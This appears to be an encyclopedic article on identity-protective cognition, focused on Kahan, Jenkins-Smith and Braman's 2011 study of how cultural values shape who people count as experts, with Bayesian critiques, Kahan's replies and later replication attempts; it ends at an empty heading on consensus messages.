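# Identity-protective cognition and who counts as an expert

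## The idea and the 2011 study

Identity-protective cognition is a proposed explanation for why people who say they defer to scientists still disagree about what scientists think. Two neighbours may both tell a pollster that climate policy should follow the experts, and each may sincerely report that the experts agree with him. The answers people give line up with their moral and political outlook, whereas ignorance alone would produce scattered answers.

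Much of the work on this puzzle comes from Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and a changing group of co-authors. They use two related terms. *Cultural cognition* is the tendency to form beliefs about risks and related facts that fit the values one shares with a group. *Identity-protective cognition* is weighing evidence so as to keep beliefs that secure one's standing in a group one identifies with. Identity protection is one motive that might produce the pattern of beliefs called cultural cognition, but finding the pattern doesn't establish the motive, since people who merely reason from different prior beliefs could form the same beliefs.

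### From cultural theory to two scales

The idea came from earlier work in anthropology. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), Mary Douglas, an anthropologist, and Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist, argued that disputes about danger are largely about what the ideal society is. Kahan explains the reasoning in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*. Once a community accepts that an activity harms people, it tends to restrict the activity and blame whoever engages in it. Beliefs about danger therefore help some ways of life and hurt others, and Douglas and Wildavsky expected people to tend to adopt the beliefs that help their own. Their main example was the environment. Someone who admires commerce and industry has a reason to doubt that factories endanger the public, because accepting the claim leads to regulation. Someone who sees commerce as a source of unjust inequality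 finds the same claim easy to believe.

Douglas sorted ways of life along two dimensions. "Group" is how far people depend on one another rather than fend for themselves, and "grid" is how far traits such as rank, sex and age determine who may do what. Karl Dake, Wildavsky's doctoral student, first tried to turn this into a questionnaire in the early 1990s. He used a separate scale for each way of life, so one respondent could score high as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian, a combination about which the theory makes no prediction.

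Kahan's group measured each dimension on one continuous scale, so every respondent has a single position on the map. The hierarchy–egalitarianism scale includes the item "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country," and the individualism–communitarianism scale includes "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives." Respondents mark how much they agree with each item, and the researchers reverse the scores of items worded in the opposite direction. The 2011 study used a short form with six items per scale, three worded in each direction.

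The two scales give four combinations, of which two matter most here. In the 2011 study, a *hierarchical individualist* is a person in the top half of the sample on both the hierarchy and individualism scales, and an *egalitarian communitarian* is a person in the bottom half on both. Kahan pictures the hierarchical individualist as the cowboy of the Marlboro advertisements, who resents outside interference with his ranch and runs it on strict ranks. Both the picture and the scale items are very American, as Douglas herself remarked. Kahan suspects that the scales would perform poorly if simply translated into Swedish or Portuguese, but he does not count that against them, since he designed them to explain disagreement within the United States.

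Douglas and Wildavsky had explained beliefs about risk by how those beliefs support a way of life. Many social scientists distrust such explanations because they seem to treat a group as an agent with its own needs. Kahan wanted to explain the beliefs by causes that operate in individual people, and identity protection was one candidate. In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007), Kahan, Braman and colleagues took the idea from social psychology and described people as seeking to "deflect threats to identities they hold" when they judge a danger.

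They tested the idea on the "white-male effect", the well-documented finding that white men in the United States worry less than women and minorities about hazards ranging from pollution and handguns to blood transfusions and red meat. The differences persist after researchers control for education, and men and women differ even among scientists who specialise in risk assessment. Earlier work had traced the effect to one group of unusually unworried white men. In a study of 1,800 people, Kahan and colleagues found that race and sex predicted concern only in combination with cultural values, and that the unworried men were those with hierarchical and individualistic values. Kahan later wrote on the Cultural Cognition Project's site that the phenomenon is really a white male hierarchical individualist effect.

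The 2007 paper did not present these men as uniquely defensive. It argued that women, African Americans and egalitarian white men also face threats to their identities and show their own patterns of alarm and calm. The study documented who worries about what, and the protective motive was an interpretation of those patterns.

### How people might miscount the experts

*Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman, 2010) applied the idea to how people judge those who report on dangers, rather than how they judge the dangers themselves. It is called "the 2011 study" here because it appeared online in 2010 and in the printed *Journal of Risk Research* in 2011. Hank Jenkins-Smith is a political scientist at the University of Oklahoma, and Donald Braman is a law professor at George Washington University. The paper examined *perceived consensus*, which is what a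 person believes most experts think, whether or not that belief is correct.

People form such a belief from the experts they can recall, and hardly ever by surveying scientists. Psychologists use the term "availability" for judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Kahan and his co-authors hypothesized a cultural version, *cultural availability*, in which people recall more experts on their own side of an issue than on the other, and so overestimate how many experts share their view.

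This could happen in several ways. People may place more trust in sources who share their values and learn about the science from them. They may look for experts who will support them. Or they may meet experts on both sides but recognize expertise selectively, accepting a scientist who agrees with them as an authority and dismissing an equally qualified one who disagrees as a hack or a partisan. Someone who does this for twenty years will overcount the experts on their own side without realizing they have been selective. In the National Science Foundation's release *Why 'scientific consensus' fails to persuade* (2010), Kahan described this as keeping "a biased score of what experts believe". The experiment in the 2011 study tests only this selective recognition of expertise, not whom people trust for news or where they look for it.

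### The survey

The first half of the study was a survey of 1,500 American adults in July 2009. For each of four statements, respondents said whether most expert scientists agree with it, most disagree, or the experts are divided. The simplest statement was that global temperatures are increasing. *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus*, a summary for reporters from The Journalist's Resource, reports that 78% of egalitarian communitarians thought most experts agree with this statement. Among hierarchical individualists, 81% thought that experts are divided or that most disagree, which leaves about 19% who thought most agree.

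The other three statements were that human activity is causing global warming, that deep underground storage can safely hold radioactive waste from nuclear power, and that letting adults without criminal records or histories of mental illness carry concealed handguns reduces violent crime. Slides for a talk by Kahan, Braman and colleagues, in *Cultural Cognition and Risk Communication*, show the answers a statistical model of the survey predicts for each group.

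| Statement | Group | Most experts agree | Experts divided | Most experts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans are causing warming | Hierarchical individualists | 16% | 57% | 27% |
| | Egalitarian communitarians | 72% | 23% | 5% |
| Deep storage of nuclear waste is safe | Hierarchical individualists | 33% | 47% | 20% |
| | Egalitarian communitarians | 19% | 45% | 36% |
| Concealed carry reduces violent crime | Hierarchical individualists | 44% | 39% | 17% |
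| | Egalitarian communitarians | 9% | 40% | 51% |

Kahan and his co-authors chose these topics because the National Academy of Sciences had issued expert reports on all of them, so they could check the answers against those reports. The nuclear waste answers are the most important because they rule out a general distrust of science in one camp as the explanation for the results. The Academy's position, that deep geological disposal is safe, suits the hierarchical individualists, and egalitarian communitarians were more often wrong about which side the experts took. The climate answers alone would have been consistent with egalitarian communitarians following the science and hierarchical individualists rejecting it.

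Kahan went further in *Why 'scientific consensus' fails to persuade* and said that no cultural group was more likely than another to be "getting it right". The table supports him if we compare how often each group thought most experts held the opposite of their actual view. About 27% of hierarchical individualists thought most experts reject human-caused warming, and 36% of egalitarian communitarians thought most experts reject deep storage. The groups differed more in how often they identified the expert view correctly when it suited their own outlook. Nearly three quarters of egalitarian communitarians did so on climate, but only a third of hierarchical individualists did so on nuclear waste. Heavier publicity for the climate consensus may explain this difference, though the survey can't show whether it does. On handguns, the Academy's reviewers had found the evidence too weak to show an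 effect in either direction. The closest answer to that is probably "divided", which the groups chose equally often.

A survey also cannot establish causation. People's values might shape what they think experts agree on, or both might come from the same newspapers and friends. To isolate one causal route, the researchers needed to control what people saw.

### The experiment

Participants imagined that a close friend was trying to work out the facts about a disputed issue and was thinking of reading a book. The friend wanted to know whether its author seemed a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert.

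They then saw the author's credentials. All three authors were fictional, and the researchers had given them elite American academic credentials. The climate author, "Robert Linden", was a professor of meteorology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a doctorate from Harvard. The nuclear waste author, "Oliver Roberts", was a professor of nuclear engineering at Berkeley with a doctorate from Princeton. "James Williams" was a criminologist at Stanford with a doctorate from Yale. Each was described as a member of the National Academy of Sciences.

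Participants then read an excerpt from the book in one of two versions, assigned at random. In the "high risk" version, Linden wrote that human-caused climate change is "beyond reasonable scientific dispute" and described rising seas, droughts and hurricanes. In the "low risk" version, Linden called that conclusion premature, pointed to glaciers that were growing, and objected that the forecasts depend on computer models with unproven assumptions. Roberts either argued that deep storage is safe, citing natural reactors in Africa whose products the bedrock had contained for some two billion years, or warned that nobody can guarantee the geology will remain stable. Williams used crime data from 1977 to 2005 in both versions. He concluded in one that concealed-carry laws cost the country about $500 million a year, and in the other that allowing concealed handguns would bring an annual gain of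 at least $6.2 billion.

Finally, participants rated on a six-point scale how strongly they agreed that the author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert on the subject. The study used *outcome switching*, a design that keeps a source's credentials or methods fixed and varies only the conclusion. If people judged expertise by credentials, their ratings would differ little between versions of the excerpt.

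The author's position on climate risk greatly affected whether people called the author an expert. According to the text of the 2011 paper by Kahan and colleagues, 88% of egalitarian communitarians and 23% of hierarchical individualists called the high-risk author an expert. For the low-risk author, the figures were 47% and 86%. The researchers' slides give slightly different estimates for climate and also cover the other two topics.

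| Topic | Author's position | Hierarchical individualists who call him an expert | Egalitarian communitarians who call him an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | High risk | 27% | 86% |
| | Low risk | 90% | 45% |
| Concealed handguns | High risk (more crime) | 26% | 80% |
| | Low risk (less crime) | 89% | 45% |
| Nuclear waste | High risk | 63% | 88% |
| | Low risk | 80% | 60% |

The discrepancy on climate doesn't affect the main point. The study randomly assigned participants one version of the excerpt, so the cleanest measure of the effect is the difference in each group's responses between the two versions. That difference is 63 points for hierarchical individualists and 41 for egalitarian communitarians in both sets of numbers. The gap between the groups varies by source. It is 65 points for the high-risk author in the paper's text, 59 in the slides, and "over 70" in *Why 'scientific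 consensus' fails to persuade*, which compares people with individualistic and egalitarian values. It therefore helps to specify which gap is being quoted.

The results for handguns were much like those for climate. Hierarchical individualists again shifted by 63 points, and egalitarian communitarians by 35. The effect was weaker on nuclear waste, at 17 and 28 points, and a majority of both groups accepted Roberts as an expert whichever book he had written, so his credentials evidently had some influence. In the survey about what most experts think, the groups also differed least on nuclear waste and most on climate. We would expect this pattern if people's selective recognition of experts affects what they think most experts believe, although three topics are weak evidence of a trend.

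### What the design leaves open

The headline comparison leaves out hierarchical communitarians and egalitarian individualists, the people with mixed values, who make up about half the sample. The other two groups sit at opposite corners of the map, where cultural theory predicts the sharpest conflict over environmental risk, so a gap of 60 points is close to the most the scales can show. Two Americans chosen at random would usually differ by much less. The underlying models use everyone's scores on the continuous scales, which loses less information than cutting the sample into groups.

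The rating question also combines two judgements by asking for one answer about whether Linden is a "trustworthy and knowledgeable" expert. A reader who thinks he knows meteorology well but suspects him of slanting it for a political cause might give the same low rating as a reader who thinks he is incompetent. This matters in a study of who counts as an expert, because more credentials might ease doubts about his competence but would do little to ease doubts about his honesty.

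The experiment also did not include an author who took no position, so it shows the gap between the two ratings but not how much of that gap is a penalty for disagreeing with participants and how much is a bonus for agreeing. If 90% of hierarchical individualists would have accepted Linden as an expert on his credentials alone, the whole effect in that group would be a penalty. If the figure were 30%, nearly all of it would be a bonus.

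The excerpts also differ in more than their conclusions. The high-risk Linden claims that scientific authorities at all major universities agree with him, while the low-risk Linden argues from particular observations and attacks the opposing method. Some participants may therefore have been rating the argument rather than the conclusion. This cannot explain the main result, because a generally weaker excerpt would have lowered the ratings in both groups, and the groups moved in opposite directions. It could still have affected how far each group moved, so the difference between 63 and 41 points does not prove that hierarchical individualists are more biased.

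Finally, the researchers asked participants about the author but did not measure whether anyone changed their mind about climate change, nuclear waste or guns. Their explanation of why public disagreement lasts, and their advice on communication, depend on the further assumption that people who dismiss a scientist they disagree with also learn less from him. That is plausible, but readers can call an author untrustworthy and still become a little less sure of their own view.

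## Identity protection or reasonable inference?

Kahan and his co-authors took their result as evidence of identity-protective cognition. Written out, the reasoning is:

1. How expert an author seems to readers depends on what he concludes.
2. Which conclusion makes him seem more expert depends on the readers' cultural values.
3. So a motive to protect their identity leads readers to rate him as they do.

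The experiment supports both premises well, but the inference to a motive holds only if nothing else about the groups would produce the same pattern. The groups probably already held different beliefs about climate change, guns and nuclear waste, and people have some reason to doubt a scientist who contradicts what they already believe. Most people would think less of a professor of medicine who announced that smoking is good for the lungs, for reasons that have little to do with identity.

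### Two readers with no identity to protect

In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) turned this worry into a general criticism of outcome switching. An experiment isolates a cause only if random assignment affects the outcome through that cause alone, a condition called excludability. They argue that outcome switching often violates this condition, because changing the conclusion changes both how politically welcome it is and other things that affect reasoning.

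In *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, the philosopher Daniel Williams (2023) explains that the conclusions people supposedly want to reach are mostly ones they already believe. When Linden, the fictional climate author, argues that the risk is low instead of high, an egalitarian communitarian reads a claim that both threatens her group's position and contradicts what she already believes, so either could explain her lower rating of Linden.

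A small calculation shows how much prior beliefs alone can affect judgments of expertise. Suppose a reliable scientist is right 90% of the time and an unreliable one 50% of the time, no better than chance. Two readers see the same credentials, and each is 80% sure that the author is reliable. They differ only in how likely they think it is that the risk is high, which reader A puts at 90% and reader B at 20%.

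Now the author reports that the risk is high. B expects a reliable scientist to report this 26% of the time: 18% from cases where the risk is high and the scientist is right, and 8% from cases where it is low and the scientist is wrong. B expects an unreliable scientist to report it 50% of the time, so the report is more typical of an unreliable scientist. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, B's trust falls from 80% to 68% (0.208 / (0.208 + 0.1)). The same method gives the rest of the table.

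| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the risk is high, before reading | 90% | 20% |
| Trust in the author, before reading | 80% | 80% |
| Trust after a high-risk verdict | 87% | 68% |
| Trust after a low-risk verdict | 59% | 86% |
| Belief in high risk after a high-risk verdict | 98% | 53% |
| Belief in high risk after a low-risk verdict | 66% | 5% |

Reader A puts more trust in the author who says the risk is high, and Reader B puts more trust in the author who says it is low. This is the same crossover that the 2011 study found, even though neither reader belongs to a group and both want only the right answer.

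The example's percentages are not directly comparable with the study's, because the 68% is one reader's confidence that the author is reliable, while the study reported the share of readers who called him an expert. If everyone in B's position called a scientist an expert whenever they were at least 70% sure he was reliable, a fall in confidence from 86% to 68% would reduce that share from 100% to zero. The large gaps in the 2011 study therefore do not rule out prior beliefs as the explanation.

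Suspicion of bias makes the swings in trust even larger. Suppose B thinks that unreliable scientists are alarmists who always report high risk, and A thinks they are apologists for industry who always report low risk. A high-risk report then lowers B's trust to 51%, and a low-risk report lowers A's to 42%.

Changes in the readers' beliefs about the risk are more informative than their ratings of the author. Given 80% trust in the author, a high-risk verdict is 82% likely if the risk is high and 18% likely if it is low, so for both readers it is about 4.6 times as likely in the high-risk case. B should therefore go from 20% to about 53%, even though B's trust in the author falls. B already allowed for a 20% chance that the author was unreliable, and giving the report less weight because trust has fallen would count the same doubt twice. At least in this simple model, prior beliefs don't explain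 why a reader would lower the author's rating and also stay at 20%. Measuring belief change would therefore help to tell reasonable doubt from dismissal, but the 2011 experiment measured only ratings.

The arithmetic also raises a problem for the innocent explanation. Reports of high risk from three independent scientists would move B from 20% to 96%. Americans have had the chance to hear from far more than three climate scientists, so if the doubters all reasoned like B, most of the disagreement should have disappeared by now. Williams offers some explanations for why it hasn't. People with different politics hear different information and trust different sources, and conservatives who see climate scientists as untrustworthy liberals can reject their claims without wanting to. Doubters may also think that the scientists copy one another, in which case three reports are only slightly better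 evidence than one. These explanations are plausible, but they require much more than different priors.

### Kahan's reply

Kahan and his co-authors had described a "closed-minded" Bayesian in 2011, whose values shape both her prior belief and the weight she gives to new evidence. She can follow Bayes' theorem exactly and never learn anything uncomfortable. The theorem multiplies her prior odds by the weight of the evidence (the "likelihood ratio", 4.6 in the example above), but it does not specify how to arrive at that weight.

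Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, developed this into an account of how to measure politically motivated reasoning, his name for identity protection in politics. He distinguishes it from confirmation bias, in which a person's prior belief determines how much weight she gives new evidence. In politically motivated reasoning, her wish to stay in line with her group determines that weight, and it also produced her prior belief. The two look much the same from outside, since in both cases people credit evidence that fits what they already think.

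Kahan also shows why counting changed minds can mislead. In his hypothetical example, Daphne puts the chance that humans are causing climate change at 33% and Rita puts it at 1%. Both judge a new study's results to be three times as likely if humans are the cause as if they are not. Daphne's estimate rises to 60% and Rita's to 3%. A pollster who asked for a yes or no would see only Daphne change her answer, and might wrongly accuse Rita of ignoring the evidence. Other people in the example have already read the study, so they rightly keep their estimates the same.

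Kahan's preferred test therefore measures how much weight people give to evidence. Researchers present one piece of evidence, vary how it bears on participants' identities, and see whether people with opposing values change the weight they give it accordingly. In a blog post, *"Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm" (PMRP)*, Kahan says the 2011 study meets this standard, and he tells sceptics to criticise studies that do rather than weaker ones.

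This answers some common complaints about the 2011 experiment, such as that one side saw better credentials or that stubborn beliefs alone were mistaken for bias. It doesn't answer Tappin and colleagues' objection, though. Kahan treats a reader's rating of Linden as a measure of the weight the reader gives to Linden's testimony, but readers A and B give the testimony the same weight and still rate Linden differently afterwards. Grouping participants by their values instead of their opinions doesn't help much either, because the values predict the opinions. Even a belief about consensus can produce different ratings, since someone who sincerely thinks that most experts see little danger has reason to doubt the expertise of a scientist who sees great danger.

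Other experiments that Kahan cites test the motive more directly. In one, people with pro-market values rated the evidence for global warming as stronger after reading about geoengineering, which uses technology to counteract warming and might make emission limits unnecessary. People with anti-market values found the evidence less convincing after reading about geoengineering than after reading that emission limits should be tighter. A stake in the policy gives people a reason to react this way, while a prior belief about whether the planet is warming gives no obvious one. The reactions could still reflect an inference about honesty, since pro-market readers might think that people who warn about climate change and are interested in geoengineering have no grudge against business.

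In another experiment, few participants had any opinion on nanotechnology beforehand, but they divided along cultural lines after reading about its risks. Ordinary confirmation bias would not predict this. However, the participants may already have had views about industry and new technology in general, and could have reasoned from those.

Tappin himself worked on a study that supports a separate role for motivation. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton revised their beliefs most when new polls pointed to the result they wanted. There was little sign of confirmation bias, as Trump supporters who expected Clinton to win mostly gave no extra weight to polls that matched their expectation. The election helped separate the effects of desire and expectation because some people hoped for one result and expected the other, which is rare on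 climate change. The study shows that desire can bias reasoning, but it doesn't show that identity biased the ratings of Linden, because wanting a candidate to win is different from protecting one's place in a group.

### Where the prior beliefs come from

Even if prior beliefs explain the ratings, identity might still be indirectly responsible if people acquired those beliefs to fit in. Williams attributes this reply to Keith Stanovich, a psychologist who grants that participants may process the evidence without motivated reasoning during the experiment but thinks their priors often reflect what they were motivated to believe. Williams answers that this may be true, but the experiments cannot support it because they contain no information about where participants got their beliefs. For example, a rancher's son might doubt climate science because he has been protecting his identity for years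 or because he believed his father.

*Group Identity and Belief Formation* reports online experiments with a representative American sample around the 2020 presidential election. Group preference appeared in people's prior beliefs, in their avoidance of sources from the other side, and in how much weight they gave their priors when updating. So group identity can affect beliefs before anyone reads an excerpt. However, biased priors could still come from years of one-sided information, and such effects are easier to find during an election because it is a contest between the groups themselves.

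Identity protection may also be reasonable in the sense that it serves a person's interests. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, points out that an ordinary person's belief about climate change has practically no effect on the climate, while disagreeing with people she depends on can lose her their goodwill. She may therefore be better off bending the evidence. Tappin and colleagues ask a different question, whether people are trying to get the facts right, and Kahan agrees that identity-protective reasoners are not.

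Good evidence from trusted sources should gradually bring people's views together if they are reasoning sincerely from different priors. But if they are protecting an identity, Kahan expects more evidence to achieve little until something changes how the belief affects their social standing.

### What people infer about scientists

Prior beliefs can explain the 2011 ratings only if ordinary people draw conclusions about scientists from what scientists say. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, tested this with 2,545 Americans. They asked participants to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans are causing climate change. At each level, participants gave their own belief and rated the scientists on either side for skill (whether an unbiased scientist could discover the truth) and bias (whether the scientist would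 take a position regardless of the evidence).

The main analysis used the 847 people who received no other information about scientists. For each extra percentage point of agreement, their belief in human-caused climate change rose by 0.24 points on average. The perceived skill of scientists who accept climate change rose by 0.15 points, and their perceived bias rose by 0.11. Skill and bias could rise together because one would expect near-unanimity from either a competent field or one whose members had united against critics.

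Republicans and Democrats started far apart, with Republicans seeing the dissenting scientists as credible and Democrats seeing them as not credible. They then updated in broadly similar ways, with small exceptions, such as Republicans' ratings of the dissenters' skill rising slightly more. Readers A and B would show the same pattern of different starting points and similar movement. However, the study can't explain the starting points. The participants were also answering a series of hypothetical questions, which is a gentler test than meeting a real scientist who says they are wrong.

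How much these inferences matter is also unclear. In their main analysis, Orchinik and colleagues estimated that 45% of the effect on climate belief operated through judgements of the scientists. The estimate was 40% in a second sample of 521 people and only 9% in a third sample of 1,446. Some spread is natural because the samples came from different survey platforms and the questions varied, but the range is too wide for any one figure to be reliable. The estimates also rest on a statistical model of how the answers were correlated, since the researchers did not vary perceived skill on its own in this analysis.

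*Sincere or motivated partisan bias in advice-taking* addresses more directly the question of whom people regard as competent. Participants favoured advice from members of their own party, and raising the stakes did not reduce the bias. Democrats wrongly believed that fellow Democrats were better at the task, while Republicans made this mistake much less. When feedback suggested that the other side was competent, participants revised their opinions substantially in its favour. The bias therefore looks like sincere error. However, Kahan describes another experiment in which payment did reduce politically biased readings of data on gun control. He adds that nobody pays citizens for accurate beliefs in ordinary life, so honest answers given for money may be weak evidence of how they usually think.

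### Culture or political ideology

A separate objection is that the scales measure political ideology under another name. The item about government interference could appear in a questionnaire on conservatism, and "hierarchical individualist" may seem to mean "Republican." However, the 2011 study's models controlled for political leanings, and cultural values still predicted the answers.

That is only a partial reply, because a single item asking whether people are liberal or conservative measures ideology crudely, and twelve items that overlap with it may pick up the ideology it missed. Kahan later answered differently, calling the question "ill-posed". In his view, cultural values, party and ideology are all imperfect indicators of one unobserved disposition, and researchers should use whichever predicts and explains best. He redrew the 2011 climate results along a scale from very liberal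 strong Democrats to very conservative strong Republicans. He still generally prefers cultural measures because he doubts that many people define themselves by ideology. In his post on measurement, he wrote that "only very odd people spend a lot of time thinking about politics".

If Kahan is right about this, the statistical controls show that the cultural scales contain some information that the political questions lack, but not that culture is the real cause instead of ideology. The theory then loses part of its distinctive link to Douglas and Wildavsky, but this makes little difference to the dispute about motive. Conservatives and liberals also differ in their prior beliefs, so switching from cultural to political scales doesn't remove the confound.

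### A design that would separate the explanations

A better version of the experiment would begin by measuring priors. Researchers would ask participants how likely they think it is that the risk is high, what share of experts they think agree, and how much they trust a scientist with Linden's credentials. They should ask some weeks beforehand because, as Kahan notes, people who have just stated an opinion may feel obliged to deny that contrary evidence moved them. Researchers could then compare hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians who started with the same beliefs, and see whether their ratings still differed.

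Participants would next read an excerpt by one of three authors. One argues that the risk is high, one argues that it is low, and a neutral author describes the question without answering it. Participants would rate the author's knowledge and honesty separately, and the ratings of the neutral author would supply the baseline that the 2011 study lacked. Participants would then state a probability for the risk again, so that researchers could compare the change in belief with the change in trust. The excerpts should contain unfamiliar evidence, because evidence that participants already know gives them no reason to change their estimates.

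Matching participants on a few stated beliefs would still leave some doubt, because they could differ in their other beliefs. The researchers would also need to change the identity stake and nothing else. Telling participants that their party endorses a claim wouldn't achieve this, because those who trust their party would treat the endorsement as evidence for the claim.

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, designed an experiment to distinguish identity protection from reasonable inference. They gave participants real party endorsements of American ballot propositions and reasons for or against them, and randomized which came first. A rational learner should reach the same conclusion in either order, but someone with a partisan motive should judge the reasons differently if she already knows her party's position. They found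 no such effect of order, although endorsements from a participant's own party moved voting intentions more than twice as much as a favourable reason did.

In a second experiment, they told participants to argue for or against a proposition. Among participants who learned their side after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than those arguing against. Among participants who learned their side before reading, they were nearly 12% more likely. Motivated reasoning appeared once people had a side to argue. However, the propositions had supporters and opponents in both parties, so identity was probably less at stake than it is with climate change or guns.

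The same method could be used to study who counts as an expert. Researchers could choose an unfamiliar risk on which the cultural groups have recently taken sides, and tell all participants which side their own group favours, half of them before they read the author and half after. Everyone would finish with the same information. If participants told beforehand judged an opposing author more harshly than those told afterwards, prior beliefs could not easily explain the difference. A null result would be harder to interpret, because participants told afterwards could still lower their opinion of the author once they learned that the author opposed their group.

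## Replications and later tests

Whether the 2011 study has replicated depends on which of three claims is meant. Later evidence is good for the claim that cultural values predict perceived consensus, and mixed for the claim that people rate experts by the experts' conclusions. It is mostly against the claim that telling people about a consensus fails to move them, which the 2011 experiment didn't test but which critics take its thesis to imply.

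### Ratings of individual scientists

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the author experiment, meaning a new study that shows people Linden, Roberts and Williams (or close copies of them) and compares the ratings by cultural values. That is a serious gap for a well-known result more than fifteen years old.

The closest test by Kahan's own group, published by Kahan, Braman and colleagues in 2010, reversed the design by keeping the arguments fixed and varying who made them. It concerned the vaccine against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer, and whether states should require it for schoolgirls. Some of the roughly 1,500 American adults in the study read arguments for and against the vaccine with no author attached, while others read the same arguments from fictional experts whose photographs and publications hinted at their values. Hierarchical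 individualists and egalitarian communitarians disagreed most about the vaccine's risks when each argument came from the kind of person they would expect to make it. They disagreed less when the experts swapped sides. People used an expert's apparent values to decide whom to believe, but the experiment didn't show that they judge people's expertise by the conclusions those people reach.

Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Values in environmental research*, came closer to outcome switching. They recruited 494 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and showed them the final slide of a fictional Dr. Riley Spence's talk about bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in many plastics. Spence concluded either that BPA harms people or that it doesn't, and some versions of the slide added that he put economic growth or public health first. Participants then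 rated him from 1 to 7 on seven qualities, including "expert", "competent" and "honest". His average rating was about one point higher when he found harm. Elliott and colleagues called their results exploratory and asked for a replication.

Hicks and Lobato (2022), in *Values disclosures and trust in science*, ran a replication with 988 American adults and a standard 14-item scale of trustworthiness. Participants rated the version of Spence who found harm 5.47 out of 7 and the version who found none 4.48. Spence's conclusion affected the ratings almost exactly as much as in the original study.

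This doesn't reproduce the most striking part of the 2011 result, though, in which each cultural group favoured the author who agreed with it. In Hicks and Lobato's data, both groups favoured the version of Spence who found harm. Participants who prioritised public health rated him about 1.16 points higher than the other version, and those who prioritised economic growth rated him 0.75 points higher. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between these two gaps runs from 0.04 to 0.79, so values may have mattered a fair amount or hardly at all.

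Several things could explain this. BPA never divided Americans as climate change does, and newspapers had mostly stopped covering it years before the study. The sample contained 574 liberals and only 248 conservatives, and a single question about growth and health is a much cruder measure than the cultural scales. The introduction also told every participant that people suspect BPA of posing health risks. Someone who knew nothing else about BPA would find a verdict of harm more believable, and that prior belief, rather than identity, would explain the higher rating.

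The two BPA studies had different results on whether people put more trust in scientists who share their values. Elliott and colleagues reported signs that they do. Hicks and Lobato found at first that participants rated Spence 0.47 points higher when his stated priority matched their own. But participants generally gave Spence higher ratings when he valued public health, and most of them valued it too, so when his priority matched theirs, it was usually public health. After Hicks and Lobato adjusted for this, the advantage of a match fell to 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero. They reanalysed Elliott and colleagues' data in the same way and again found no statistically significant advantage.

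That result seems to conflict with the HPV experiment, but the two studies differ too much to settle the matter. One line about national priorities reveals much less about someone's cultural identity than a photograph and a list of publications, and the HPV experiment measured beliefs about the vaccine rather than ratings of the expert.

The 2011 rating question had a weakness: it asked about knowledge and trustworthiness together. In the replication, Hicks and Lobato measured competence, integrity and benevolence separately, but the three were so strongly correlated (0.75 to 0.92) that they averaged them. People who doubted Spence's honesty generally doubted his competence too, so splitting the question might not have changed the 2011 pattern much.

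Bhatti and Wald (2026), in *There is not one public*, sorted 927 American adults into five groups by how credible they find scientists, from "Enthusiasts" to the "Estranged". All five groups rated scientists' competence above their integrity and goodwill. If that also holds for disputed topics like climate change, people doubt a distrusted scientist's motives more than their ability. The Estranged and the "Skeptics" gave scientists lower ratings on both topics in the survey, extreme heat and a disease that spreads from animals through food, so some distrust looks general rather than selective. This complicates the 2011 account, in which people of all outlooks respect science and disagree only about who speaks for it. Bhatti and Wald did not vary what any scientist concluded, so they can't say how much distrust is general and how much depends on the conclusion.

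Surveys offer some indirect support for the selective kind. Elliott and colleagues cite earlier work in which conservatives placed more trust in scientists who serve economic production, and liberals in scientists who study its harms. In *Public Perceptions of Who Counts as a Scientist for Controversial Science*, Suldovsky, Landrum and Stroud (2019) asked Americans whom they regard as a scientist in news coverage of climate change and genetically modified organisms. Political ideology and knowledge of science affected the answers. Credentials did too, and respondents most often gave the label to people with doctorates in biology or chemistry. Columbia Public Health describes preliminary evidence from a global study that the link between ideology and distrust of climate scientists may be slightly stronger among educated people, who might be better at reading evidence selectively. These are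 all correlations, and prior beliefs could produce them as easily as identity could.

### Who thinks the experts agree

Later surveys match the 2011 study's findings on perceived consensus much more closely. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), in *The Gateway Belief Model*, asked 6,301 Americans what percentage of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused global warming is happening. Before they received any information, liberals answered 76% on average and conservatives 62%. Both averages were well below the roughly 97% that reviews of the research support.

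The 14-point gap is not directly comparable to the gap of more than 50 points in the 2011 survey, because the 2011 figures compare opposite corners of the cultural map and come from a question with only three answers. Someone who thinks 62% of scientists agree could reasonably choose "divided", and someone who says 76% could choose "agree", so a modest difference in estimates can produce a large difference in how many people choose each answer.

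The same researchers had earlier reported, in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* (2017), that only 13% of Americans knew the consensus was above 90%, and that liberals were about five times as likely as conservatives to know it. They also cited state-level data showing that the gap between liberals and conservatives had shrunk over six years, which is some evidence that public information can reach both sides.

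The link with politics may be weaker elsewhere. Czarnek and Kossowska (2024), in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence on the link between the perception*, surveyed 699 Poles about COVID-19 vaccines. Respondents' estimates of how many medical scientists considered the vaccines safe correlated only weakly with right-wing ideology (-0.24) but strongly with trust in scientists (0.69).

These surveys measure ideology instead of cultural values and cover climate change and vaccines. They do not retest the finding on nuclear waste, the main evidence that the bias affects both sides, so a new survey on that topic would be more useful than another on climate. The surveys also don't show why the gap exists. Van der Linden and colleagues think conservatives may simply have heard less about the consensus, after decades of campaigns to cast doubt on it.

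### The dispute over consensus messages

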